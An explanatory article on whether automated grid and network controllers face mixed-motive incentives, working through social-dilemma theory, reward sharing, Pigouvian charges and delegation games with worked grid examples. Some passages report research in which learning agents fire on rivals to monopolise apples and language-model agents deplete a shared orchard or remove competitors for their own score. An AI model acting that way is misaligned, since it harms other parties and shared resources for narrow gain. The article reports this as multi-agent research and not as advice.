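# Do automated infrastructure controllers face mixed-motive incentives?

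## The gathering-game result and the objection to applying it to infrastructure

Power grids and data networks depend on automated controllers, which are software or hardware that acts on infrastructure without a person approving each action. Every controller has an objective, which is whatever its makers built or trained it to achieve, and an owner, which is the organisation it acts for and which bears the financial result. When many controllers act on one network, they may face a common-interest problem, in which all parties rank the outcomes alike and any failure comes from a lack of information, skill or coordination. Or they may face a mixed-motive interaction, in which the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Better communication can solve a common-interest problem but may do little to resolve a mixed-motive one.

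In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues make much the same distinction, using the terms miscoordination and conflict. They expect groups of AI agents to spread into energy management, transport networks and other critical infrastructure. When discussing how such agents might exhaust a shared resource, they cite a 2017 study in which two programs competing for apples in a game learned to shoot at each other. Whether that study applies to power grids at all is open to dispute.

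### The Gathering game

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind put two agents in a small two-dimensional world with a supply of apples. An agent scores one point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of frames (ticks of the game's clock). Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. The researchers pointed out that competition over the apples is the only possible reason to fire, because neither agent earns points for a hit.

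Each agent learned by trial and error, and nobody programmed it to fight. It used its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward from each available action. It had eight actions: stepping in four directions, turning left or right, firing, and standing still. It saw only the part of the map around and ahead of it, and it treated its rival as part of the environment, without modelling the rival as a fellow learner.

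The researchers varied how fast apples grew back, which set their abundance, and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game, which they called the cost of conflict. (The name is slightly misleading, because a long absence hurts the agent that was hit but gives the one that fired more time alone with the apples.) After 40 million steps of training, they counted how often the agents used the beam, relative to the time both were in play. The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal was long, and fired less when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the rate of fire, it almost always increased it.

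To see what kind of game the agents were in, the researchers then matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones and tabulated the scores. Most of the cases that met the formal conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. Leibo and colleagues traced this to greed, the temptation to remove the rival and take every apple, and fear, the danger of being the only one who doesn't attack. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents each get some because they tend to take turns knocking each other out.

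A further experiment varied the agents and kept the environment the same. Agents that gave more weight to future reward fired more, probably because the benefit of removing a rival arrives late. Larger networks also made agents more aggressive, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. A larger store of past experience made them less aggressive, because it helped them dodge more than it helped them aim. In a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by catching prey together, larger networks made the agents more cooperative. The study therefore does not support the idea that more capable learners are generally more aggressive. Individual scoring did not always lead to aggression either, since even the most far-sighted agents did not fire when apples grew back faster than one agent could gather them.

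In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's own announcement of the gathering-game result, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) suggested that such models might help people understand and control the economy, traffic systems and the environment. This was a hope for the method, as the apple-gathering experiment included no market, network or operator.

### What researchers do with the game now

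The 2017 agents, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, are outdated by current standards, but researchers still use the game as a test bed. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write the agents' behaviour as a Python program. Ten agents ran the program together, and the model revised the code between rounds. With the best programs, the team collected about 4.6 apples per step, compared with 0.8 for a conventional learning algorithm. Some programs divided the map into territories and never had the agents fire.

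Other groups have used successors of Gathering in which apples regrow faster when other apples remain nearby, so overpicking can kill the orchard. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, put teams of five language-model agents in an orchard of this kind. Each agent was rewarded only for its own apples and could not talk to the others. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, and every team picked all the apples before the trial ended. Claude's agents worked out that waiting for regrowth yields more apples and kept the orchard alive longest, but from the third trial almost all of them stopped holding back. One wrote a reminder to "eat the good ones before rivals do", where the rivals were four other copies of the same model. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), agents in a related version that keeps the beam end up using it to reduce the number of competitors,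 and the apples last because fewer agents are left to pick them.

### Four controllers on a grid

Infrastructure controllers do very different jobs, but electricity supplies good examples because everything connected to a grid shares one physical quantity, its frequency. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) explains how this works. It comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main grid. The generators in a large grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second in North America. The grid itself can store almost no energy, so frequency rises when generators feed in more power than customers and losses take out, and falls when they feed in less. Small imbalances partly correct themselves, since many motors draw less power at lower frequency and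 most generators have governors that respond by adding more. Large ones can damage equipment or trigger disconnections. Frequency therefore shows whether the whole grid has too much or too little power at a given moment, but not who caused the mismatch.

The eastern and western grids of North America each contain many areas, and in each area a balancing authority must keep supply and demand matched. Its control system calculates the area control error, which is the difference between the actual and scheduled power crossing the area's borders, corrected for the area's share of frequency support. If frequency is exactly on target and an area that scheduled an inflow of 100 megawatts takes 130, its error is minus 30 megawatts, and the control system signals generators to produce more. Certrec's *NERC Terminology Glossary* reproduces NERC's definition of this process, which gives its aim as keeping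 the error within the bounds of the reliability standards. FERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Reliability Standard* repeats what NERC told FERC, the US energy regulator, about the purpose of one such standard, which is to hold the frequency of the whole interconnected grid within set limits. Profit plays no part in this control process. In most cases the balancing authority does not trade power, and marketing agents acting for generators and consumers arrange the deals.

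A generator's voltage regulator measures the voltage at the generator's terminals and adjusts the current in its electromagnets to hold that voltage near a set value. The regulator acts locally and quickly, but the set value normally has to suit the surrounding network. An old NERC filing lists a standard on this subject, titled "Generator Operation for Maintaining Network Voltage Schedules".

A company that owns a large battery makes money by charging it when power is cheap and selling the power when prices are high. Its bidding software forecasts prices, tracks the energy left in the battery and submits offers to the market. The software's objective is usually to maximize the owner's revenue minus the cost of battery wear.

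Data centres monitor the incoming voltage and can switch to batteries and diesel generators when it dips. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* lists the parts that can cut demand during a momentary disturbance, including uninterruptible power supplies, cooling drives and the customer's own protection schemes. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* describes an incident in which data centres took more than a gigawatt of demand off the grid after an equipment failure, partly to protect cooling and other equipment. A larger case followed on 22 July 2026. According to Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, a fault on one transmission line in Northern Virginia led numerous data centres to switch to backup power, and roughly 3,000 megawatts of demand disappeared. Grid frequency rose sharply because power stations were still generating enough to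 meet the earlier demand.

### The objection

An engineer who runs a grid could look at that list and fairly ask what any of it has to do with apples. Laid out as an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The conflict in the gridworld depends on individual rewards: each agent scores only its own harvest.
2. Deployed controllers receive objectives concerning system-level cost, reliability or regulatory compliance, and these come from one operator or a coordinating authority.
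3. So deployed controllers do not face the incentives that produced the conflict.

The first premise is well supported. Since a hit earned nothing in Gathering, an agent that cared equally about both harvests would have had no reason to hit the other, except in the rare case where the other was in the way. Leibo and colleagues did not test this directly, because they never ran the game with the two scores pooled. But Gallego (2026) comes close to stating it in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*. In that study, one program controls all the agents, with a measure of the group's welfare as the target, and Gallego remarks that the dilemma then becomes a problem of joint coordination and scheduling. Engineers who train several controllers on a shared reward want the same effect.

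The agents in Guo and colleagues' orchard study were also copies of one model, but they still depleted the apples because each copy was playing for its own score. The two studies differ in many other ways, including what the agents could see and whether they acted through a written program or step by step, so comparing them is not a clean test. Still, the comparison suggests that running the same software is not enough to give agents a common interest.

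Gallego also notes that shortsighted code can recreate behaviour that looks like a dilemma even when the program serves the whole group. In the earlier of Gallego's two studies, some programs written with only the average score as feedback contained elaborate combat routines, which wasted moves, even though the agents had nothing to fight about. Shooting is therefore weak evidence of conflicting interests, and so is the behaviour of two grid controllers that seem to work against each other.

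The second premise is the doubtful one. It fairly describes the voltage regulator and, at least within one area, the balancing loop, but it is false of the battery software, whose objective is one company's revenue. It also does not fit the data-centre switch, because its designers set it to protect the customer's equipment, and its settings need not account for grid frequency. The premise also conflates two arrangements. One operator that owns all the controllers can give them a single objective and bear the whole cost of failure. A coordinating authority sets rules for organisations that keep separate accounts, and a firm can obey every rule while still preferring that somebody else pay for the reserves.

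Rejecting the premise does not establish the opposite conclusion, though. In Gathering, agents with individual rewards fought only when resources were scarce or when firing removed a rival for long enough to be worthwhile. A battery owner who chases high prices will often discharge when the grid is short of power, which is what everyone else would want. The gridworld agents also had no owners, so only their score was at stake. For a real controller, what is at stake could be its programmed objective or the interests of the firm that installed it, and the two may differ.

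The answer may therefore differ between settings. Where a single operator runs every controller, the objection is probably right, and problems between controllers will usually be miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues name one principal deploying several agents as perhaps the most likely way for a common-interest problem to arise in practice, though they also foresee profit-seeking companies deploying agents that use or manage common resources such as communication networks. Neighbouring grid areas are harder to classify, because each authority answers for its own error while all share the same frequency. Market participants plainly have separate interests, but it is unsettled how far prices and penalties align them. For owners of equipment on a shared grid, the answer depends largely on whether staying connected through a disturbance would impose a burden that they would rather leave to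 others. It is also possible that nobody ever asked them to stay connected. NERC (2026) issued its highest level of alert on large computing loads after finding that grid organisations generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with them, which is consistent with this simpler explanation.

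## What makes an interaction mixed-motive

A simplified example with invented prices illustrates the difference between mixed motives and poor coordination. Two neighbouring grid areas, A and B, have separate owners, and each is short of 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a given hour. An area can correct its own shortfall by buying power at €60 per MWh, or €6,000 in total. If it doesn't, the frequency of the shared grid falls, which costs A and B €40 each for every uncorrected MWh. The neighbour's €40 is an external cost, meaning a cost that one party imposes on others without paying for it. Real balancing between areas involves many more rules.

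| | B corrects | B leaves its shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A corrects | A −€6,000, B −€6,000 | A −€10,000, B −€4,000 |
| A leaves its shortfall | A −€4,000, B −€10,000 | A −€8,000, B −€8,000 |

If only A corrects, it pays €6,000 for power and still bears €4,000 of damage from B's shortfall. B bears the same damage but buys nothing. Whatever B does, A is €2,000 better off not correcting, because correcting costs it €60 per MWh and saves it only €40. The same is true of B. So neither corrects, and each loses €8,000, when each would have lost €6,000 if both had corrected. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering.

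### Common-interest, zero-sum and mixed-motive rewards

A reward function, or payoff function, assigns a party a number for every combination of actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies games by how the parties' reward functions relate. In a common-payoff game, all parties receive the same number in every outcome. In a constant-sum game, their numbers always add up to the same total. If that total is zero, the game is zero-sum, and with two parties, one side's gain equals the other's loss. A general-sum game places no restriction on the numbers.

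A common-payoff game is the simplest kind of common-interest problem, since parties with identical rewards must rank the outcomes alike. Areas A and B would be in a common-payoff game if one company owned both and scored both controllers on total cost. Ignoring legal fees, they would be in a zero-sum game if the hour were over and the two owners were arguing about who should pay a €4,000 bill.

Mixed-motive interactions fall between these extremes. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that virtually all dealings between people are of this kind. The class is so broad that a more precise test is needed to tell whether a particular pair of controllers belongs in it.

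### Why different rewards are not enough

One formal approach defines mixed-motive games as those that are neither purely cooperative nor zero-sum. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that handle both images and text, counts a game as mixed-motive if, in at least one situation, the agents' rewards differ and do not add up to zero. But a game can meet this condition without any conflict between the agents.

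Suppose one company owns both areas and wants each controller to learn which costs it causes. The company can give each controller a difference reward, which is the group's result minus what the result would have been if that controller had taken a default action. Here, the default is to leave the shortfall uncorrected. When both areas correct their shortfalls, the company loses €12,000. If A had left its shortfall, the company would have lost €14,000, so A's controller scores 2,000. If A corrects and B does not, A's controller again scores 2,000 and B's scores zero.

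Those rewards differ and do not add up to zero, so they meet the *VS-Bench* condition. Yet A's choice has no effect on B's score, and each controller does best by doing what the company wants. Garrido-Merchán proves that difference rewards preserve the pure Nash equilibria of the original common-payoff game. (A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no party can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, and it is pure if nobody chooses at random.)

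The condition also wrongly includes some purely competitive interactions. For example, two traders who split a fixed €100 can receive €60 and €40. These payoffs differ and don't add up to zero, but every euro one trader gains is a euro the other loses.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, define mixed-motive settings in much the same way but add a more precise condition for conflict. Their agents learn by adjusting their behaviour in small steps, and a conflict occurs when the direction that would improve an agent's own return points against the direction that would improve the group's average return.

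In the two-area example, an area that leaves one more MWh uncorrected saves €20 but costs the two areas together €20, so its own interest conflicts with their joint interest. If power cost only €30 per MWh, leaving it uncorrected would cost the area €10 and the pair €50, so each owner would correct its shortfall out of self-interest. If power cost €90, correcting would lose money even for the pair, since it prevents only €80 of damage. The private and joint interests conflict only when power costs between €40 and €80 per MWh.

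So the same two areas, with the same separate owners, may be in conflict or not, depending on the price of power that hour. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of environments for training agents with mixed motives, also treats the balance of cooperation and competition as a continuous parameter, ranging from pure teamwork to pure rivalry.

Kim and Sycara's infrastructure example is a traffic system in which each intersection's controller tries to reduce local congestion and, in doing so, may disrupt traffic across the city. The example fits their condition, but if the city owns all the lights, the conflict is between objectives the city chose.

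### The social-dilemma inequalities

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive interaction in which each party is drawn to a choice that leaves all worse off if all make it. In the standard two-party version, each party can cooperate, which here means correcting its shortfall, or defect, which means leaving it. Leibo and colleagues state the conditions for a social dilemma in terms of one party's four possible payoffs. The party receives R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, S (sucker) when it cooperates and the other defects, and T (temptation) when it defects and the other cooperates.

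| Condition | In words | In the two-area example |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | Cooperating together is better than defecting together | −6,000 > −8,000 |
| R > S | Cooperating together is better than being the only one to cooperate | −6,000 > −10,000 |
| 2R > T + S | Cooperating together is better than taking turns to exploit each other | −12,000 > −14,000 |
| T > R (greed) | Exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with it | −4,000 > −6,000 |
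| P > S (fear) | Defecting together is better than being the only one to cooperate | −8,000 > −10,000 |

A social dilemma must meet the first three conditions and at least one of the last two. The least obvious condition is that 2R exceeds T + S. It would fail if one area's purchase could cover both shortfalls, because taking turns would then be cheaper than both areas buying power every hour. The owners would mainly have to agree on whose turn it was.

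In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) think a social dilemma should meet a stricter standard: the group's total payoff must rise whenever one more party cooperates, whatever the others do. Areas A and B meet this standard, since their combined loss falls from €16,000 to €14,000 when one corrects and to €12,000 when both do.

Willis and colleagues illustrate what the stricter standard excludes with three taxpayers whose government wastes money once it has too much, so the group does best when exactly two of them pay. The taxpayers need both a reason to pay and a way to agree on who is excused, which Willis and colleagues consider a social dilemma combined with a coordination problem. They also reject a broader definition that includes any game with an equilibrium that everyone would prefer to escape. For example, if two players each earn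 a point for choosing the same action and both choose at random, they will match only half the time, and neither can improve on this alone. But both players want the same thing, so the bad result comes from an inability to coordinate.

Greed and fear do not always occur together. The game called chicken, for example, has greed without fear. Suppose the grid can absorb a shortfall of 100 MWh fairly well, but a shortfall of 200 MWh costs each area €20,000 instead of €8,000. An area that expects its neighbour to do nothing will now correct its own shortfall, because losing €10,000 is better than losing €20,000. An area that expects its neighbour to correct will still leave its own shortfall uncorrected, because it then loses only €4,000.

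Suppose instead that a shared power plant charges €35 per MWh if both areas order from it and €60 if only one does. Correcting together costs each area €3,500, less than the €4,000 it would lose by leaving its shortfall while the other corrected. This removes the greed, but the fear remains because an area that corrects alone still loses €10,000, compared with €8,000 if neither corrects. This is a stag hunt, which Leibo and colleagues class as a social dilemma and Garrido-Merchán calls the canonical coordination game. Both labels are fair. If B makes a believable promise to correct, A has no reason to cheat, whereas in the original prisoner's dilemma A would still gain €2,000 by letting B correct alone.

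### Conflicts that are not social dilemmas

Looking only for social dilemmas would miss some real conflicts. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of language models' behaviour in mixed-motive games, includes Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course similarly describes two friends who want to meet in town but cannot communicate, and who each slightly prefer a different place.

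The same problem can arise on a power grid. Suppose A and B must shut down the power line between them for repairs, and they can do the work only if they choose the same month. A saves €3,000 if the work happens in April and €2,000 if it happens in October, and for B the figures are reversed. If they choose different months, neither saves anything.

Here, insisting on one's own month is defecting and accepting the other's month is cooperating. If both insist, A chooses April and B chooses October. If both give way, A chooses October and B chooses April. They save nothing in either case, so R equals P and the first inequality fails. There is also no conflict under Kim and Sycara's condition once the areas have settled on a month, because if either switched alone, both would lose. Each owner still has €1,000 at stake in the choice of month. They might miss the repair window because each held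 out for its own month or because nobody telephoned, and the missed repair would look the same in both cases.

### Schelling diagrams

A table of four outcomes can't represent an interaction between more than two parties. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses Schelling diagrams to check that its game environments contain social dilemmas. These diagrams plot an agent's average reward against the number of other players who cooperate, with one line for an agent that cooperates and another for an agent that defects.

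In a social dilemma, agents must get a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and a cooperator must do better in a cooperative group than when defectors exploit it. Defecting must also have a higher payoff than cooperating for at least some number of other cooperators. The motive to defect is fear if this holds when few others cooperate, and greed if it holds when many do.

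For areas A and B, the diagram's horizontal axis has only two points, one for a neighbour that leaves its shortfall and one for a neighbour that corrects it. If the neighbour leaves its shortfall, an area gets −€10,000 by correcting its own and −€8,000 by leaving it. If the neighbour corrects, the figures are −€6,000 and −€4,000. Both lines rise because either choice gives a better result when the neighbour corrects, but the line for leaving is always €2,000 higher. Each area therefore has both fear and greed as incentives to leave its shortfall.

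Nobody knows the payoffs in the *SocialJax* games in advance, so Guo and colleagues had to measure them. They used agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual rewards as defectors, mixed the two in different proportions, and averaged the results over 30 episodes. Such a diagram covers only the behaviours that training produced, and an untested strategy might do better than either.

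The results varied between games. In Clean Up, agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. The river needs at least three cleaners, but once it has enough, an agent earns more by only picking apples, an incentive called greed. In Harvest: Open, where overpicking can kill the orchard, an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else did, but preferred to defect if some of the others were defecting. A single defector could badly reduce everyone's returns because it tended to take the last apple in a patch, which then never regrew.

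The number of parties also matters. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents on individual rewards in a similar orchard and gradually added more agents. All five training runs kept the orchard productive with two to four agents, but performance collapsed with five to seven. An agent keeps the whole value of an apple it picks but bears only a share of the lost regrowth, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

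### Reward exchange and joint ownership

A Schelling diagram can reveal a dilemma, but reward exchange gives a measure of its strength. Each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. With *n* agents, agent *i* then receives

*s* × (its own reward) + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

Agents are fully selfish when *s* is 1. When *s* is 1/*n*, each agent receives the group average and so wants what is best for the group. The dilemma is weaker when an agent needs to share less of its reward before cooperating becomes its best choice.

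Correcting loses A €2,000 and saves B €4,000. Suppose each owner keeps a fraction *s* of its own gains and losses, and the other owner receives or pays the rest. A's net gain from correcting is then −2,000*s* + 4,000(1 − *s*), which is positive as long as *s* is below two thirds. At that threshold, A values a euro of B's money half as much as a euro of its own.

In their 2023 paper, Willis and colleagues give a general formula for a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma, *c*/(*c* + *d*(*n* − 1)), where *c* is the total benefit a cooperator gives to the others and *d* is what it would gain by defecting. With *c* at €4,000, *d* at €2,000 and two areas, this gives the same two thirds. If the same €4,000 of external damage were spread over nine neighbours, each area could keep only about 18 percent of its reward. If each of the nine suffered the full €4,000, the share would return to two thirds. A larger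 grid does not automatically have a worse dilemma, because much depends on whether more neighbours increase the total damage or only divide it into smaller shares.

Guo and colleagues applied reward exchange to learning agents in *SocialJax*. They expressed the amount of sharing as the weight an agent gives to another agent's reward relative to its own. The table shows average returns for three of their games.

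| Weight on another agent's reward | Coins | Clean Up | Harvest: Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 39 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 93 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 162 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 163 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 (common reward) | 164 | 970 | 420 |

Coins is a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour penalises that player. A weight of one half was enough to get nearly all the available benefit, which is also the threshold for A and B. Harvest: Open needed a fully common reward, even though its Schelling diagram showed mainly fear. Promises would help in a game like that, but these agents could not make them, and one defector could ruin a patch for everyone.

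Clean Up is the exception, because the agents did much worse with a common reward than with partial sharing. Guo and colleagues suggest that when everyone receives the same reward, an agent struggles to tell which of its actions helped and can benefit from the others' work while doing little itself. Agents can therefore do poorly under a common reward because learning is difficult, even when their interests don't conflict. All the returns in the table need the same caution, since they depend on both what the agents were rewarded for and how well they learned to get it.

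Joint ownership corresponds to the fully shared end of this scale. If one company owned both areas, it would lose €12,000 when both corrected, €14,000 when one did and €16,000 when neither did. It would correct every MWh, because spending €60 on each would prevent €80 of damage. The dilemma disappears even though the physical problem and the price of power are unchanged. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that replacing each player's reward in a prisoner's dilemma with the sum of both makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. He adds that this is a different game, and that an engineer who makes such a change must report it as a change to the problem. Imagining joint ownership is therefore useful for finding a conflict between separately owned areas, but it does not show that the owners have already solved it.

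### Prices and potential games

A charge can also remove the dilemma while leaving the owners separate. Leaving a MWh uncorrected costs an area €40 and correcting it costs €60, so a charge of more than €20 per uncorrected MWh makes correcting the better choice. The table compares four arrangements. The second row gives the combined result for a single owner, and the other rows give area A's result.

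| Arrangement | Both correct | Only B corrects | Only A corrects | Neither corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners, no charge | −€6,000 | −€4,000 | −€10,000 | −€8,000 |
| One owner (combined result) | −€12,000 | −€14,000 | −€14,000 | −€16,000 |
| €30 charge, paid to a grid authority | −€6,000 | −€7,000 | −€10,000 | −€11,000 |
| €40 charge, paid to the neighbour | −€6,000 | −€8,000 | −€6,000 | −€8,000 |

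The €30 charge works at the assumed power price but would not at every price. If power cost €75 per MWh, correcting would still be worthwhile for the pair, because it prevents €80 of damage. But an owner would leave the shortfall, because its own €40 of damage plus the €30 charge comes to only €70. A €60 charge would cause the opposite mistake if power cost €90, since the owner would buy €90 of power to prevent €80 of damage. A €40 charge equals the external cost, which makes it what economists call a Pigouvian toll, and an owner facing it corrects exactly when correcting is worthwhile for both.

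When the €40 goes to the neighbour, it also compensates the neighbour in full. A then loses €6,000 if it corrects and €8,000 if it doesn't, regardless of what B does. Correcting therefore improves A's result by €2,000 and the combined result of the two areas by the same amount. Each score is €8,000 lower than under the difference rewards with a single owner, but the incentives are the same.

This arrangement is a potential game, meaning that when one party alone changes its action, its payoff changes by the same amount as a shared quantity called the potential, which here is the combined result. *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020) lists two simple types of potential game. In one, all parties have identical interests, as the two controllers do when a single owner scores both on total cost. In the other, no party's payoff depends on what the others do, as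 with the €40 payment.

Engineers like potential games because they are predictable. As Garrido-Merchán explains, whenever one party makes a change that improves its own payoff, the potential rises. If the game has finitely many outcomes, parties making such changes one at a time can never return to an earlier outcome, so they must eventually stop at an equilibrium, though it may not be the best one. In one of his examples, the potential has two peaks, and where the parties start determines which peak they reach.

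A potential game can also lead everyone to a bad outcome, and the original two-area dilemma is an example. Without a charge, an area that switches to correcting always loses €2,000, so −€2,000 times the number of areas that correct is a potential. It is highest when neither area corrects, so controllers that keep improving their own results will settle there. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Decentralized Cooperative Data Exchange using Network Coding* (2014) warns that a potential does not guarantee an efficient equilibrium. An operator therefore has to check that the potential rises and falls with the joint result, as it does with the €40 payment.

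### A four-question test

Precise payoffs are rarely available for a real grid or data network, but four questions can identify most mixed-motive interactions without them.

1. Who bears the costs? If all the costs fall on one organisation's accounts, its controllers may still work against each other, but the cause will be their information, skill, coordination or objectives. Separate accounts make a conflict possible without proving that there is one.
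2. Can one party gain at another's expense? Area A can, since leaving its shortfall saves it €2,000 and costs B €4,000. The repair dispute also qualifies, because A gains €1,000 if it holds out for April until B gives in. Two controllers with different scores do not qualify if neither can gain by making the other worse off.
3. Would joint ownership change the choice? With power at €60 per MWh, a single owner would correct shortfalls that separate owners leave. At €90 a single owner would leave them too, so an uncorrected shortfall would be no evidence of a conflict. If a single owner's controllers would fail in the same way because of a broken sensor, say, the fault is in the engineering.
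4. Does an existing rule or price already remove the gain? This depends on the amount and on whether anyone enforces it. A charge of €15 per MWh only cuts the gain from leaving a shortfall from €20 to €5, so the dilemma remains. A charge of €25 removes it, provided that somebody measures the shortfall and collects the money.

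## Whether the incentives belong to the controller or to its owner

A frequency controller compares a measurement with a target and sends a signal. It has no money of its own and loses nothing if the grid runs short of power. An engineer could therefore object that it has no motive that could conflict with anyone else's. This objection goes further than the earlier one about system-level goals, because it would apply even if every controller on the grid had a different owner.

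*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the doubt more precise by defining an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent by this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

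An installed thermostat also fails the test. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained controllers the same way, because training would produce different behaviour in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer learns.

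Whether a controller has an incentive therefore depends partly on what one counts as part of it. For infrastructure, it makes sense to include whoever chose the settings, the formula or the reward, since those choices can introduce a conflict of interest.

### Fixed rules, optimisers and learners

A fixed-rule controller applies the same settings to every measurement until somebody changes them. Examples include a power station's governor and the protection systems that disconnect equipment during a voltage dip. One of the governor's settings is its deadband, the range of frequencies around the target in which it does nothing. A wide deadband saves the machine from constant small adjustments but makes other power stations do more of the correcting.

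Scott (2024), in a presentation for the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), describes how tight deadbands gradually disappeared from Australia's main electricity market. Neither the market's rules nor its paid frequency services required them, and a rule change later brought them back. Owners may have widened the deadbands to reduce wear while others held the frequency steady, which would be a conflict of interest. Or they may have had no reason to think the setting mattered. The rule change doesn't show which explanation is right, because an order to tighten the deadbands would work in either case.

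A change in payments is a better test because it alters what the owner earns but leaves the machine as it was. On 8 June 2025, the market began paying participants whose equipment helps keep the frequency stable, with money from those whose equipment disturbs it (AEMO, 2025). The official aim is to encourage behaviour that lowers the overall cost of controlling frequency, according to AEMO's *Frequency Performance Payments project*. *Incentivising primary frequency response*, from the trade site WattClarity, explains that the older charging method did little to reward fast, helpful responses. At the launch, WattClarity's *The commencement of Frequency Performance Payments (FPP)* (2025) left open how behaviour would change. If owners now retune their equipment, that will be evidence that money influences their settings. If they don't, it may be because the earlier rule had already made them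 tighten their deadbands.

An optimiser, such as the bidding software for a battery, calculates which action gives the best value of a formula. Any conflict arises from which costs the formula includes. In the two-area example, an optimiser that counts only area A's costs will leave the shortfall uncorrected, but the same software will buy the power if its formula also includes the damage to B.

This makes an optimiser fairly easy to test. An engineer can enter a charge of €25 per uncorrected MWh, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes. But if the formula has no term for the charge, the charge won't affect the output until somebody adds one, and the response will again come from the owner and the software together.

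A learning controller adjusts its behaviour during training to raise its reward, so the reward can introduce a conflict. If the reward is the owner's profit, the controller may learn to raise it at a neighbour's expense, even though nobody programmed it to do so. Engineers can test for this by retraining the controller with different payments and comparing the results. Changing the payments after training may not affect the controller's behaviour, even if the original reward did put the owner's interest in conflict with the neighbour's.

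A response to payments shows that money affects behaviour, but it does not establish a conflict. A company that owned both grid areas would also change its purchases when the price of power changed. To establish a conflict, one must also show that one owner gains at another's expense.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a model that distinguishes the owner's incentives from the controller's. In a delegation game, each principal (here, an infrastructure owner) hands all its decisions to one agent (the controller). The game has two sets of payoffs for the same actions, one for the agents' objectives and one for what the principals get.

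Their example has two automated vehicles, each of which can take the autobahn or a beachfront road. A vehicle scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each vehicle's score by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Sourbut and colleagues stipulate different preferences for the passengers. In each pair of numbers below, the first number is for the first vehicle or passenger and the second is for the other.

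| First vehicle's route | Second vehicle's route | Vehicles' scores | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each vehicle scores more on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3 each. Their combined score would rise from 6 to 8 if they split up, but the one on the beachfront would get only 2. Judging by these scores, the vehicles are in conflict over which one gets the autobahn to itself.

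The passengers have no such conflict. The first never does worse by taking the beachfront, and the second never does worse by taking the autobahn. If they had to share a route, the first would prefer the beachfront and the second the autobahn. But if each took their own preferred route, they would receive 4 and 6, the best result in the table for both. The vehicles instead take them both down the autobahn, and they receive 2 and 3. Controllers with faulty objectives can thus create a conflict that their owners do not have.

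Correcting one objective would fix this. If the first vehicle used its passenger's payoffs, it would take the beachfront, the second would stay on the autobahn, and both passengers would get their best result. Teaching the vehicles to take turns on the autobahn would help less, giving the passengers average payoffs of 3.5 and 4.5.

Sourbut and colleagues call it a control failure when an agent does not act in line with its principal's preferences, and a cooperation failure when agents do not work well together. Either can be a problem of alignment, because preferences differ, or of capability, because an agent or group lacks the competence to satisfy them. All their examples involve the two vehicles.

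| | Alignment problem | Capability problem |
|---|---|---|
| Control failure | The first vehicle takes the autobahn although its passenger prefers the beachfront | The second vehicle takes the beachfront because it miscalculates the best route |
| Cooperation failure | Each vehicle's objective is to have the autobahn to itself | The vehicles cannot plan or communicate well enough to avoid congestion |

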